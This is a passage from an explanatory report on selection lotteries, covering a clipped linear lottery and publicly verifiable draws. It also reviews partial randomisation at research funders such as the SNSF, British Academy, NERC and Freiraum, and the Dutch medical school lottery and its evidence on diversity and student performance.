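The paper also shows that, with scores between 0 and 1, the total expected loss across all places is never more than k(1 − k/n)/(4w). For the department at a slope of 5, this limit is 0.094, or about three points per place. Any equally smooth lottery has a worst-case loss at least five-eighths as large, so a different design could not reduce it much.

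This lottery also avoids the difficulty with Broome's proportional weights, which depend on where the scale of claims begins. Adding 0.10 to everyone's score leaves all the chances in the Clipped Linear Lottery unchanged, because b falls to compensate. But the department has to defend its choice of slope, w, instead. Two people's scores must differ by at least 1/w before one person can be certain of a place while the other has no chance. At a slope of 10, that difference is 0.10. If the error in the difference between two averaged scores has a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier example of an averaged ranking, 0.10 is two standard deviations, a reasonable standard for calling two people clearly different.

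Even then, the chances in the middle may be hard to justify. At a slope of 10, C's lead of 0.02 over D makes its chance of selection 20 percentage points higher than D's, although the lead is less than half a standard deviation. At a slope of 5, the difference falls to 10 points, but F then has a chance of selection and B can lose.

Smoothness can also conflict with ex post validity. If every range is very narrow and no two overlap, validity requires the department to follow the ranking exactly, so a tiny change in two scores can swap a winner and a loser. The department can avoid the conflict by treating one candidate as clearly better than another only if their scores differ by more than 1/w. Nobody has tested whether reviewers and applicants find a smooth lottery more acceptable than one with three groups.

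### Weights and entries

A weighted draw can make the department seem to know more than it does. The difference between C's 40% and D's 30% comes from one model out of ten, and even with many more models, the counts would not measure how much better C is.

Coarser weights are easier to defend. The department could group C, D and E and give each of them the group's average chance, which is a third. With B still at 0.9 and F at 0.1, the chances add up to the two places available. C, D and E have the same chance whether or not B and F stay in the draw, so the department can decide separately whether to group the three and whether to keep B and F in.

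Repeat entries are a problem even in an equal draw. If C enters twice against D and E, C's chance rises from a third to a half. A university can prevent this by matching names and dates of birth. A research funder has more trouble, because two members of one laboratory can submit nearly the same project under different names. The funder could allow each team one entry, or treat overlapping projects as a single entry.

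Entering again in a later year is different because the places are new and others can enter again too. Someone who reaches an equal draw among three people in each of three years has a 70% chance of winning at least once. The institution should still decide beforehand whether to give past losers better odds, since doing so reduces new applicants' chances.

### A draw that anyone can check

An official who prefers C could hold a fair draw in private and, if C loses, discard the result and draw again. With up to three attempts, C's chance rises from 33% to 70%. Publishing the computer program doesn't prevent this. Such programs usually start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same result. The official could try seeds until one selects C, then publish that seed, and anyone who reran the program would also get C.

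The remedy is for the institution to fix the list of entrants and the method before anyone knows the random number. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has long chosen the voting members of its nominating committee this way. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes a method that lets the public verify that the choice is unbiased.

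According to btw.media's *the nomcom lottery and the insider pool*, the committee's chair announces the pool and the method in advance, and the method must use random data that is not yet known. Anyone must be able to repeat the calculation, which produces an ordered list of names. The first ten become voting members, except that no more than two may have the same main affiliation. The community then has time to challenge the result before the committee begins work. For the 2025–2026 committee, the chair named the random data sources in advance and published a list of 192 volunteers in the order the calculation would use.

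The department could adapt this procedure:

1. Publish the rules for accepting people outright, entering the draw, setting the chances and replacing winners who withdraw.
2. Give each entrant a code number, and publish the codes in order with the chance that belongs to each.
3. Name a future public event that will supply the random number, such as a particular national lottery draw, and a substitute in case it does not take place.
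4. After the event, put the result through a published formula that turns it into a number between 0 and 1.
5. Announce that number and the winning codes, and allow a few days for objections before sending offers.

In an equal draw, C could have the numbers from 0 to 1/3, D those from 1/3 to 2/3 and E the rest. If the formula gives 0.47, D gets the place, and all three can confirm it with the published list, which uses codes to protect their names.

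The department needs a rule for withdrawals because a second draw gives officials another opportunity to influence the result. An equal draw can put all three entrants in order, so the place passes to the next person if the winner declines. Systematic sampling produces winners but no reserve list, so the department would have to specify a further draw in advance, with its own future random number.

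The same applies to any balance the department wants among those it admits. If it draws again because the first result contains too few applicants from state schools, it is choosing the outcome. It can instead announce a limit beforehand, as the standards body does for affiliations. Such a limit changes applicants' chances, so the department should recalculate those chances before publishing them.

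Observers can check only the draw itself. They can confirm that 0.47 belongs to D, but not that F deserved to be left out. A dishonest official could still favour C by adjusting the margin of accuracy or the threshold for entry. The department should therefore record and date these settings before it scores the current applicants.

A public random number can also undo the benefit of separate draws. If ten departments hold equal draws among C, D and E, list them alphabetically and use the same evening's lottery numbers, they will all pick the same person. To avoid this, each department can add its own name and the year to the lottery numbers and run the combined text through a hash function, a standard program that turns any text into a fixed but random-looking number. Each department will then get a different number from the same lottery numbers.

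## What research funders found when they drew lots

Research funders have more experience with selection lotteries than universities or employers, and several have published figures on who applied, who won and what it cost. Nearly all their draws follow assessment by human experts, not by a model. *Assessment lotteries*, from the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), adds that lotteries are generally limited to funding proposals, because hiring and promotion are more complex. Funders' findings on how applicants respond to a draw probably apply to AI-based selection too, but their methods for deciding who enters the draw need more adapting, because models make different mistakes from people.

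Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, made an early case for having reviewers identify the best proposals and then drawing lots among them. They argued that panels cannot rank strong proposals accurately, and that bias matters more when there is little money. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already drawing lots for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research. Times Higher Education reports that most applicants surveyed approved.

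Funders differ in how much they leave to chance. In a Volkswagen Foundation programme for risky ideas, a panel filters out weak proposals and awards half the money to the strongest, according to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*. A draw among the remaining proposals decides the other half. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that the researchers who monitored this trial found a more diverse group of winners. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas Programme also splits its awards equally. Experts choose twelve and a draw decides another twelve, according to Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress*. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) leaves much less to chance than either of these funders.

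### How the Swiss foundation decides who enters

The SNSF tried lotteries in a postdoctoral fellowship scheme from 2018 to 2020, according to Research Professional News' *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used if peer review and debates cannot separate*, and then allowed them in all its schemes. The SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised* and a factsheet for SNSF panel members set out the current procedure:

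1. Outside experts usually review the proposal first. At least two panel members then assess it independently, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).
2. The panel may reject clearly weak proposals without discussing them.
3. The panel discusses the others, and each member votes electronically. Nobody sees the votes until everyone has voted.
4. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking.
5. The foundation's National Research Council sets the funding line, the point in the ranking where the money runs out.
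6. If the line runs through a group of proposals that the ranking cannot separate, the council may draw lots among them.

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, developed the statistical model. For proposal i and panel member j, it treats a vote as the sum of four parts:

vote = overall average + θᵢ + λᵢⱼ + random error

Here θᵢ is the quality of the proposal and λᵢⱼ is how generous or strict the member is. The adjustment for strictness helps when a member misses a vote. Suppose three members each give two proposals a 7. A fourth, who is always strict, gives the first proposal a 5 but cannot vote on the second because of a conflict of interest. The first averages 6.5 and the second 7, although nobody preferred the second. The model adjusts for the fourth member's strictness, since a 5 from this member is not unusually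 low.

From the votes, the model calculates the probability that any proposal is better than any other. A proposal's expected rank is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each competitor is at least as good:

ERᵢ = 1 + Σ Pr(θₖ ≥ θᵢ), over all other proposals k

Suppose three proposals, P, Q and R, compete for two grants, and the model gives these probabilities:

| Proposal | Chance of being best | Chance of being second | Chance of being third | Expected rank | Middle 50% of possible ranks |
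|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88% | 9% | 3% | 1.15 | 1 |
| Q | 8% | 54% | 38% | 2.30 | 2 to 3 |
| R | 4% | 37% | 59% | 2.55 | 2 to 3 |

The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal that the budget covers, which here is 2.30. P's whole range is better than 2.30, so P gets the first grant without a draw. The ranges for Q and R include 2.30, so Q and R enter a draw for the second grant.

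The width of the range largely determines the size of the draw. With a 95% range, P's possible ranks would run from 1 to 3, so P would also have to enter the draw and would lose a third of the time. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% range "a political choice". Lotteries are controversial, and the foundation wanted small draws. But a proposal that just misses the draw may still have nearly a 25% chance of belonging above the line.

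### How often the Swiss draw lots

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to real votes from the February 2020 fellowship round. After a first sorting, five panels had discussed 79 of the 181 applications and could fund 32 of them. The method would have given these results:

| Panel | Discussed | Fellowships | Accepted outright | Entered in a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 11 | 4 | 4 | none |
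| Social sciences | 18 | 7 | 7 | none |
| Biology | 18 | 8 | 8 | none |
| Medicine | 14 | 7 | 5 | 4, for two places |
| Science and engineering | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4, for two places |

Drawing two proposals from four replaces, on average, one of the two that the ranking would have chosen, so the two draws together would have changed the recipients of about two of the 32 fellowships. Eight of the 181 applicants (4.4%) would have entered a draw. The share is similar across the foundation as a whole, where Horizons reported that lots had decided 4.5% of project applications so far.

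Small changes in the analysis can still greatly change an applicant's chances. In the first version of the paper by Heyard and colleagues, the social sciences panel accepted six proposals outright and held a draw between the seventh and eighth. In the final version, which used the same votes, the panel accepted seven and held no draw. The eighth applicant's chance fell from 50% to zero, a real example of the jumps that Goldberg and colleagues found in lotteries with three groups.

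In 500 simulated competitions between 50 proposals, the typical error in a proposal's rank was about 1.9 places with the foundation's method and 2.1 with simple averages. The improvement is modest, and some of the researchers worked for the foundation. The method's main advantage is that it shows which proposals the votes cannot separate.

### Why model scores need wider ranges

A university could put its models' scores into the same program, treating each model as a panel member, but the ranges would be too narrow. The program would count only the differences between models, not the errors they share because they learned from the same past applicants. In the earlier example of an averaged ranking, the program would rank C almost certainly ahead of D, so there would be no draw.

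The department should therefore base the ranges on the shared error, which had a standard deviation of 0.05 in that example. The middle 50% of plausible values for C's lead of 0.015 then runs from about −0.02 to 0.05, so the department cannot tell the two apart on this evidence.

Panels have a milder form of this problem. Their members know different things and vote separately, but they vote just after discussing the proposal together. Pier and colleagues found that discussion can bring the members of one panel to agreement while another panel reaches a different verdict. The Swiss ranges cannot include differences between panels when only one panel has voted.

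### The British Academy's equal draw

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, relies on chance far more. Since 2022 it has used a lottery to award its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), its Fellows first check whether each application meets a quality threshold. About 60% do, and they all enter the draw with the same chance, so even the best application can lose to one that barely passed.

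The clearest change at the British Academy was a rise in applications, from about 600 a round to about 1,200. The Academy made 212 awards from 1,200 applications in the 2025 round, a success rate of 18%, and 244 awards in the 2025–26 round, a rate of 19%. With 600 applicants, 212 awards would have meant a success rate of 35%. The Academy had hoped to reduce the burden on its assessors, but they now have twice as many applications to check, though each check may take less time than a full ranking.

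Applications might have risen without the switch to partial randomisation. To account for this, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy*, subtracted the change in applications for the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships from the change in small-grant applications, assuming the two would otherwise have moved together. They found about 500 additional applicants a year. Numbers rose in every demographic group they examined, and at both the large research universities of the Russell Group and other universities. The rise was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian applicants.

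The winners changed too, mostly because the applicants had changed. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications before the trial and 19% during it, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Before the trial, their success rate was about 83% of other applicants' rate. If that ratio had stayed the same, the growth in their share of applications would have raised their share of awards to about 16%. The new way of choosing winners therefore accounts for at most one of the six percentage points, and even that could be due to rounding.

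Their share of awards was still slightly below their share of applications. An equal draw can cause such a gap only by luck, so any lasting disadvantage must arise when Fellows apply the quality threshold. Applicants of Black or Black British heritage rose from 3% to 4% of applications and from 2% to 3% of awards. These figures are too small and too heavily rounded to divide in the same way.

The mix of institutions winning awards changed little. Independent researchers and those based outside Oxford, Cambridge and London won 85% of awards before the trial and 87% during it. The Academy says the number of applications from outside those three cities did not change, but it presumably means their share, since total applications rose so much. If so, the two-point rise came from the assessment or the draw, not from a change in who applied, and it could easily be chance. Some awards went to universities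 that the Academy had rarely or never supported, such as Abertay and Northampton.

An institution that scores applicants with a model should expect a lottery to affect who applies, which matters more for a model than for the Academy's Fellows. If the department announced a lottery and got 16 applicants instead of eight, its selection rate would fall from 3/8 to 3/16. The new applicants might also differ from those in the model's training data, which could make their scores less reliable. The department should repeat its test for borderline candidates after the lottery's first year.

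### The luck of one draw

Lotteries also have small samples, so an institution can mistake one lucky draw for evidence of a fairer system. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) introduced a partial lottery in 2023. It funds its highest-rated proposals outright and draws lots among strong proposals just below them. In July 2025, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body to which NERC belongs, published *NERC 'Pushing the Frontiers'*, which compares four rounds of the new scheme with four rounds of the two schemes it replaced, each with about 605 applications.

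UKRI also worked out what other results the same draws could have produced. The table shows the gaps in success rates in percentage points, with the last column giving a result nearer the middle of the likely range:

| Groups compared | Earlier schemes | New scheme, actual draws | New scheme, more typical draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| White applicants and all others | 16 | 9 | 12 |
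| Applicants without and with a declared disability | 15 | 7 | 8 |

Men, white applicants and those without a declared disability had higher success rates in both schemes. All three gaps were smaller in the new scheme, but the improvement for women was probably luck, because more typical draws would have left a slightly larger gap than before. The ethnicity gap narrowed by seven percentage points, about three of which came from the luck of the draws. Only about 60 applicants to the new scheme were not white, so three points represents about two grants. UKRI found no statistically significant difference between the old and new schemes in any of the three gaps.

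A larger draw would not have helped much. When UKRI simulated one among every proposal its assessors had judged fundable, the gaps remained. A draw cannot correct bias in the ratings that determine who enters.

The share of applicants from ethnicities other than white also rose, from 6.5% to 9.7%, and the share with a declared disability rose from 1.7% to 5.8%. UKRI does not attribute these increases to the lottery, because the pool of eligible researchers and its own efforts to attract a wider range of people may also have changed. Universities also screen most applications before submitting them, because NERC limits how many they can send.

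### Drawing lots before review

The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education draws lots before peer review in its Freiraum programme, which funds new approaches to university teaching with up to €400,000 per project. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied the programme's first three rounds. In 2022, the foundation accepted the first 600 proposals it received for review. In 2023 and 2024, applicants instead submitted an outline of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 outlines by lot, invited full proposals from the winners and sent these to reviewers.

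In 2024, 5,792 eligible outlines entered the draw and 500 won, so each had about a 9% chance. The foundation funded 152 projects, or about 30% of the winners and under 3% of all the outlines entered.

This saved a lot of work. An outline took the applicant and any collaborators about 11 hours on average, and a full proposal took them 72. Luebber and colleagues put the total cost in staff time at €4.19 million, 68% less than the €13.13 million it would have been if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. The difference equals almost a fifth of the €50 million available for projects. The outlines took roughly 65,000 hours in total and the full proposals 33,000, so a shorter outline form might save even more.

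The estimate depends on what applicants said they would have done without a lottery, and only about 16% of them answered the survey. Luebber and colleagues add that teaching grants are rare in Germany, so an ordinary competition might attract unusually many full proposals. The saving could be smaller for research grants.

Women made up 40.8% of applicants and 38.0% of winners in 2022. In 2024, they made up 45.1% of applicants and 47.4% of winners. If women's success rate relative to men's had stayed at its 2022 level, the change in applicants would have raised their share of winners to about 42%. The other five points came from stages after application or from chance. The lottery could have favoured women only by chance. Reviewing had also changed, from one academic and one student per proposal to two academics and one student.

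The evidence for the increase among winners is fairly weak. Luebber and colleagues used a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the share of women would not fall. Under the usual two-sided test, neither year's increase among winners would be significant at the 5% level. The study also compared the lottery with first-come, first-served selection, which may disadvantage people with less free time or support. It does not show how the lottery compares with ordinary peer review.

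### The missing evidence on quality

None of these evaluations measured the quality of the research or teaching that the lotteries funded. The British Academy says its three-year trial was too short to do so, because grants last up to two years, and it has extended the trial to 2028. Luebber and colleagues could not read the proposals. Reviewers told them that the quality was about as expected, but those reviewers saw only the draw's winners and could not compare them with the thousands of outlines that lost.

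A simple calculation shows how much quality could be at stake. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution and that reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with it. The table shows how far the average winner would be above the average applicant, in standard deviations of quality:

| Scheme | Reviewing and ranking everyone | The lottery as designed | Share of the benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
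| British Academy, 2025 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |
| Freiraum, 2024 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 50% |

Each lottery would lose about half of what selection could achieve. The percentages in the last column do not depend on the correlation, as long as it is the same in both systems. The Academy's real loss is probably smaller, because other studies found that reviewers distinguish poorly between strong proposals. The Swiss method should lose very little, since it changes so few awards.

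Luebber and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether drawing first lowers quality, because peer review also makes mistakes, and a funder with fewer proposals could assign more reviewers to each. More reviewers would help, but in this example the reviewers of the 500 proposals would need almost perfect judgement to close the gap. A stronger argument for drawing first is that it saves about €9 million in staff time. This argument is weaker with AI scoring, because scoring 6,000 applications costs little more than scoring 500, so drawing first would mainly save the applicants' time.

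Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, point out that lotteries create new opportunities to study what funding does for researchers. Because only chance separates winners from losers in an equal draw, a later difference in their output shows the effect of the money, but not whether the draw chose worse projects than a panel would have.

To find that out, a funder can compare its panel's rankings with the winners' later results. It would need about 190 winners to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. The Swiss fellowship round would have produced four such winners, so a funder with small draws would have to combine many rounds or several schemes. The British Academy could get enough from a single round, but only if its Fellows also ranked the applications instead of only checking them against the threshold.

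### What experts know

Critics object that a draw makes no use of experts' ability to judge how a project fits with existing knowledge. A specialist may know that another laboratory has already tried the method and failed, or that the result would settle an old dispute. She may also notice that two proposals are for nearly the same experiment, whereas a draw could select both.

Swiss funders answer that they draw lots only after this expertise has had its effect. They write in the University of Groningen's *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* that "It is not our intention to replace peer review". Marco Bieri, who ran the foundation's pilot, told Horizons that the criteria sometimes cannot separate two applications. If the specialist persuades her colleagues during the discussion, the votes will separate the proposals and there will be no draw. Otherwise, the model counts her vote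 like anyone else's, and thirteen less informed votes may outweigh it.

This answer works less well for the other schemes. The British Academy's Fellows can reject a flawed project, but their views on which qualifying project is best have no effect. In Freiraum, 91% of eligible applicants lose before any expert judges their ideas, although every winning project still has to pass review.

A department that scores applications with models and then draws lots could not give the Swiss answer, because no expert would have read the applications. It could if lecturers first read the applications from C, D and E, and the department drew lots only when the lecturers found no good reason to prefer one of the three.

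## What universities found when they drew lots

The Netherlands chose medical students by lottery for more than forty years. For part of that time medical schools also selected some students themselves, so researchers could compare the two groups. Evidence on lotteries at selective American colleges comes mainly from simulations.

### How school grades set the odds

Until 1972, anyone with the right school qualifications could study medicine in the Netherlands. As applications and costs rose, the government limited places and introduced a draw, as ten Cate recounts in *Rationales for a Lottery Among the Qualified to Select Medical Trainees* (2021). The draw was unweighted at first. Records of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, from 1974–75 show that the Duparc committee had just recommended a weighted draw, but the universities' Academic Council preferred an unweighted one, partly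 because it expected the limit on places to be temporary. The government eventually adopted the weighted draw.

An applicant's average in the national school-leaving exams, marked out of 10, determined their weight in the draw. According to ten Cate, an applicant with an outstanding average had three times the chance of one with a bare pass. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (1998), a government memorandum to the lower house of parliament, proposed cutting the number of classes in the draw from six to four, with weights of 9, 6, 4 and 3, and giving a place without a draw to anyone who averaged 8 or more.

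The table shows the results of these weights for 400 applicants, 100 in each class, competing for 132 places, if chances are proportional to weights.

| Average exam grade | Weight | Chance of a place |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or higher | no draw | 100% |
| 7.5 to just under 8 | 9 | 54% |
| 7 to just under 7.5 | 6 | 36% |
| Second-lowest class | 4 | 24% |
| Lowest class | 3 | 18% |

Losers could try again in later years, which weakened the effect of the weights. In this example, someone in the highest class is three times as likely as someone in the lowest to win a single draw, but only twice as likely to win at least once in three draws (90% compared with 45%). The memorandum proposed a limit of two attempts to improve the chances of new school-leavers, but applicants could still enter three times in 2009–10. That year, 1,540 of the 6,363 valid applicants were trying for the second or third time,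 according to the Raad voor Volksgezondheid en Samenleving's *Achtergrondstudie De kosten verruimen of loslaten numerus fixus* (2010).

### The pupil who lost, and the end of the draw

Times Higher Education's *Star student challenges lottery* (July 1996) reported on Meike Vernooy, a 17-year-old whose teachers predicted an average of 9.6. Erasmus University Rotterdam had seen her work in its laboratories and promised her a place. But she lost the national draw, in which 6,072 people had applied for 1,750 places, according to Tes's *Lottery costs top medical student university place*. Dekker (2008) writes that a pupil with a 9.6 average lost three times. Ten Cate dates all three losses to 1996, but the draw was annual and Vernooy took her exams that year, so if she was that pupil, two of the losses must have come later.

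Such a case was bound to happen eventually, because with the weights in the table, an applicant in the highest class of the draw had about a 10% chance of losing three times in a row. But the public was angry, and in a 1998–99 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the politician Lambrechts said the case had shown that the system needed more room for motivation and achievement. Applicants with an average of 8 or more gained direct entry, and from 2000 medical schools could select up to half of their students themselves.

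Accounts of the lottery's end give different dates because Parliament abolished it several years before the draws stopped. *Decentralised selection*, from the federation of Dutch university medical centres (NFU), gives 2013, the year of the Act that ended it. *Lessons learned from 15 years of non‐grades‐based selection for medical school* gives 2017–18 as the first intake without a national draw.

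Full selection soon raised concerns about equal opportunity. In February 2023 the lower house voted to allow lotteries again, as Folia's *Lower House passes bill* (2023) reported. Under the resulting Act, described in the University of Groningen's *Framework for admission to fixed quota degree programmes* (2023), each institution can now choose its own method. Organisations representing universities and students had favoured weighted draws, according to Times Higher Education's *Netherlands plots cautious return to degree admission lotteries*. But Groningen ruled out weighted draws and made an equal draw its standard method.

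Groningen's medical school was the first in the Netherlands to return to a lottery, in 2025. Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* reports that three of the country's eight medical programmes now hold draws that give applicants equal chances, and four select all their students. Utrecht fills 238 places by lottery and 59 by selection.

No one has settled whether a lottery or selection is better. In *Investigating the support for equitable admissions policies in health professions education*, ten stakeholders preferred a lottery, ten preferred selection and none wanted a combination. Twelve experts in the same study supported a partial lottery.

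### Did selected students do better?

From 2000 to 2017, students selected by their school sat in the same classes as students admitted through the national draw. *Non-cognitive selected students do not outperform lottery-admitted students in the pre-clinical stage* summarises the early studies. They found little difference between the two groups, but schools were then selecting only 1.5% to 6.2% of their students. One study found that selected students were more committed to health care in their first two years but did no better in their courses.

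Later results from Rotterdam were more favourable to selection. The school there first assessed applicants' personal qualities and activities, then tested their academic ability. Students who passed both stages dropped out less often than lottery students and got higher grades in their clerkships (periods of hospital training). Success in the academic tests was associated with lower dropout, and success in the first stage with better clerkship grades. Students selected on non-academic criteria alone did no better before the clerkships than lottery students.

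Results at other schools also differed. Erasmus Magazine's *House of Representatives supports return of lottery system* reports that Groningen researchers found little difference between selected and lottery-admitted students in 2017, whereas Maastricht found that selected students did better. A review, *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions*, calls the evidence inconclusive and adds that the differences seem to shrink as students progress. Ten Cate knew of no reported difference after graduation.

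Small samples may explain some of the null results. If 10% of lottery students drop out and selection halves that rate, a study would need about 435 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nijmegen admitted 330 students a year, according to *The effect of curriculum sample selection for medical school*. A school of that size would need almost three years of students if it split them equally between the two groups. If it selected only 1.5% to 6.2% of its students, it would have 5 to 20 selected students a year.

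### What the comparison can establish

Admission rules and applicants' own choices, as well as chance, determined which group students ended up in. *How Different Medical School Selection Processes Call upon Different Personality Characteristics* describes how Groningen admitted 1,055 students between 2009 and 2011. Applicants with an average of 8 or more got places first. Others could volunteer for the school's own selection, and those it rejected entered the weighted draw with everyone who had not volunteered. Selected students may therefore have been more motivated from the start, while the lottery group included people the school had turned down. The rules announced in 1998 also allowed people to try selection after losing a draw, so some selected students may have had an extra year to prepare.

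The comparison is harder to interpret because the draw favoured applicants with high grades, while schools could not use grades in their own selection until 2017. If the two groups performed equally well, selection could still be better than a draw with equal odds, because interviews and tests may have added about as much as weighting by grades did.

*Selection into medicine*, a study of Maastricht students who started between 2011 and 2013, avoided one of these problems. It compared students the school had selected with students who had tried selection but got in through the national draw, most of them after the school had rejected them. It left out lottery students who had never tried selection. Both groups had therefore volunteered for selection, so willingness to take part could not explain a difference between them. Because the draw admitted some rejected applicants, the study also had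 their results, which a university normally lacks.

The comparison is still weak evidence about close cases, because the rejected group includes both near misses and much weaker applicants. The weaker applicants alone could account for a large gap between the averages. To learn whether its judges can separate C from D, a university should compare the lowest-ranked people it selected with the highest-ranked people it rejected who then won the draw. It should also compare people with similar school grades, since the weights gave applicants with high grades a better chance of appearing in the data.

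### Who gets in when a lottery has a minimum standard

The researcher Lianne Mulder found that diversity among Dutch medical students fell after the lottery ended, as Fluit reports in *A winning lottery ticket*. Wealthier parents can pay for courses that prepare their children for selection tests. In Rotterdam, the only selection method that predicted academic success was a trial course followed by an exam, but it disadvantaged applicants with a migration background or a foreign diploma.

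Mulder nevertheless told Erasmus Magazine that a lottery alone would not make doctors representative of Dutch society, because many young people never reach the required type of school. An equal draw can choose only among those who qualify. On average, a group's share of the places is therefore:

expected share = (members of the group who meet the standard) / (everyone who meets the standard)

Suppose 20% of applicants belong to a group whose test scores average half a standard deviation below everyone else's, with the same spread. The table shows how the minimum standard affects the group's share, with the standard measured from the average of the other applicants:

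| Minimum standard | Others who qualify | Group members who qualify | Group's expected share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below | 84% | 69% | 17.0% |
| At the average | 50% | 31% | 13.4% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 7% | 9.5% |

If a college accepts only people at least one standard deviation above the average, 9.5% of its students come from this group. A draw among everyone above the average would raise that share to 13.4%. But a college that also considers applicants' circumstances might already admit 15% from the group, and the same draw would lower that share. If the standard for entering the draw excluded the same proportion of every group, each group's share of places would match its share of applicants.

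Dominique Baker and Michael Bastedo simulated such draws for selective American colleges, in a study that AERA (2021), the American Educational Research Association, announced. They used national surveys of school pupils and set minimum school grades, minimum scores on the SAT (a standard admissions test) or both. The lower standard was the level that three-quarters of students at moderately or highly selective colleges reach, and the higher one was the level that half of them reach. The table compares those students with the people who would qualify for a lottery in the more recent survey, which followed pupils who were in ninth grade in 2009:

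| Group of students | Women | Black | Latinx | Family income up to $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students at these colleges | 53% | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Lower SAT standard (1040) | 49% | 5% | 11% | 14% |
| Lower grade standard | 60% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| Both lower standards | 54% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Both higher standards | 52% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

The lower grade standard leaves the shares of Black and Latinx students unchanged but reduces the share of men to 40%. Requiring both grades and test scores cuts the share of Black students by at least half.

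Baker and Bastedo concluded that most lotteries would sharply reduce the shares of low-income students and students of colour. For low-income students, this depends on which colleges are used for comparison. Under either single lower standard, their share is slightly higher than at the colleges in the table, but no higher than the 16% at the most selective colleges. An earlier commentary in Education Week (2007) also argued that a lottery above a high academic threshold was unlikely to help either group.

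A single draw can also differ from the average. Baker and Bastedo simulated 1,000 draws of 1,400 students for each standard. If 5% of the qualified applicants are Black, the Black share of a class would range from roughly 3% to 7% across 1,000 draws. Separate draws by income made the simulated classes more economically diverse but did not raise the Black or Latinx share.

These simulations include everyone who meets the standard, whether or not they would apply. The British Academy's experience suggests that announcing a lottery can change who applies. A small partial lottery also changes the make-up of a class much less than a national draw does. If a university fills 5% of its places by lot, and the draw raises a group's share of those places from 10% to 20%, the group's share of the whole class rises by only half a percentage point.

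### Removing race from a ranking

In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions, so colleges had to remove race from the models they used to rank applicants. Lee, Harvey and colleagues studied the consequences in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (2024). They trained a model on 44,293 past applications to a highly selective, engineering-focused university, then used it to rank 15,540 applicants from the 2022–23 cycle. The admissions office wanted to read the top fifth first.

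The researchers built 1,000 versions of the model with race data and 1,000 without, each from a resampled set of past applications. They calculated every applicant's self-consistency, the measure from Cooper and colleagues. They counted a result as consistent if this measure was at least 0.95, which means at least 97.5% of the versions agreed.

| Result for the applicant | With race data | Without race data |
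|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top fifth | 9% | 5% |
| Consistently outside the top fifth | 60% | 53% |
| Neither | 31% | 42% |

Applicants whom the models consistently choose make up 45% of the top fifth with race data and only 25% without. Arbitrariness, measured as one minus average self-consistency, was 39% higher without race data. The likely reason is that the models were predicting past decisions that had taken race into account, so removing race took away useful information.

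Without race data in the models, arbitrariness increased for most racial and ethnic groups. It fell slightly for Black applicants because the models more consistently left them out of the top fifth, so selection can become less arbitrary for a group while its chances get worse. The share of under-represented minorities, as the application form defines them, in the top fifth fell from 53% to 20%. The average test result in the top fifth rose only from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, a difference of about ten points on the SAT.

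If the university drew lots among the inconsistent cases, about 6,500 applicants would compete for some 2,300 places in the top fifth. The draw probably wouldn't restore the earlier mix, because the entrants would still be chosen using models without race data. Officers also use the top fifth only to choose which applications to read first. In the later experiment by Lee and colleagues, admission decisions hardly depended on which of two scores officers saw.

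### Incentives, balance and the belief that a place was earned

A pupil who already qualifies for an equal draw cannot improve her chances by getting better grades. In 1998 the Dutch government justified steeper weights by arguing that pupils at every level should have a reason to do their best. But weights by class make small differences in grades matter a great deal. In the earlier example, raising an average from 7.4 to 7.5 increases the chance of a place from 36% to 54%, and raising it from 7.9 to 8 increases it from 54% to 100%.

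Selection can encourage wasteful effort too. Erasmus Magazine reported that more than forty Dutch students said they had repeated a school year to raise their average. A partial lottery keeps most of the incentive to study, because a pupil does not know whether she will be borderline, and better work could get her a place outright.

A university may also want to shape its class as a whole. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 case about a law school, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a lottery would make the nuanced judgement needed to assemble a diverse class impossible. Baker likewise warned that colleges would have less control over students' subjects and activities. But applying the same criteria to everyone may unintentionally produce a uniform class. Marieke Schuurmans, the vice dean for education at Groningen's medical centre, said its students had become more and more alike under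 selection. Ten Cate adds that medicine needs many kinds of doctor.

A university can keep some control by dividing the places before the draw, for example between subjects. Schuurmans would like to reserve places for people from the region, who are more likely to stay and work there. The law restricts such divisions. In the United States, for example, racial quotas are unlawful.

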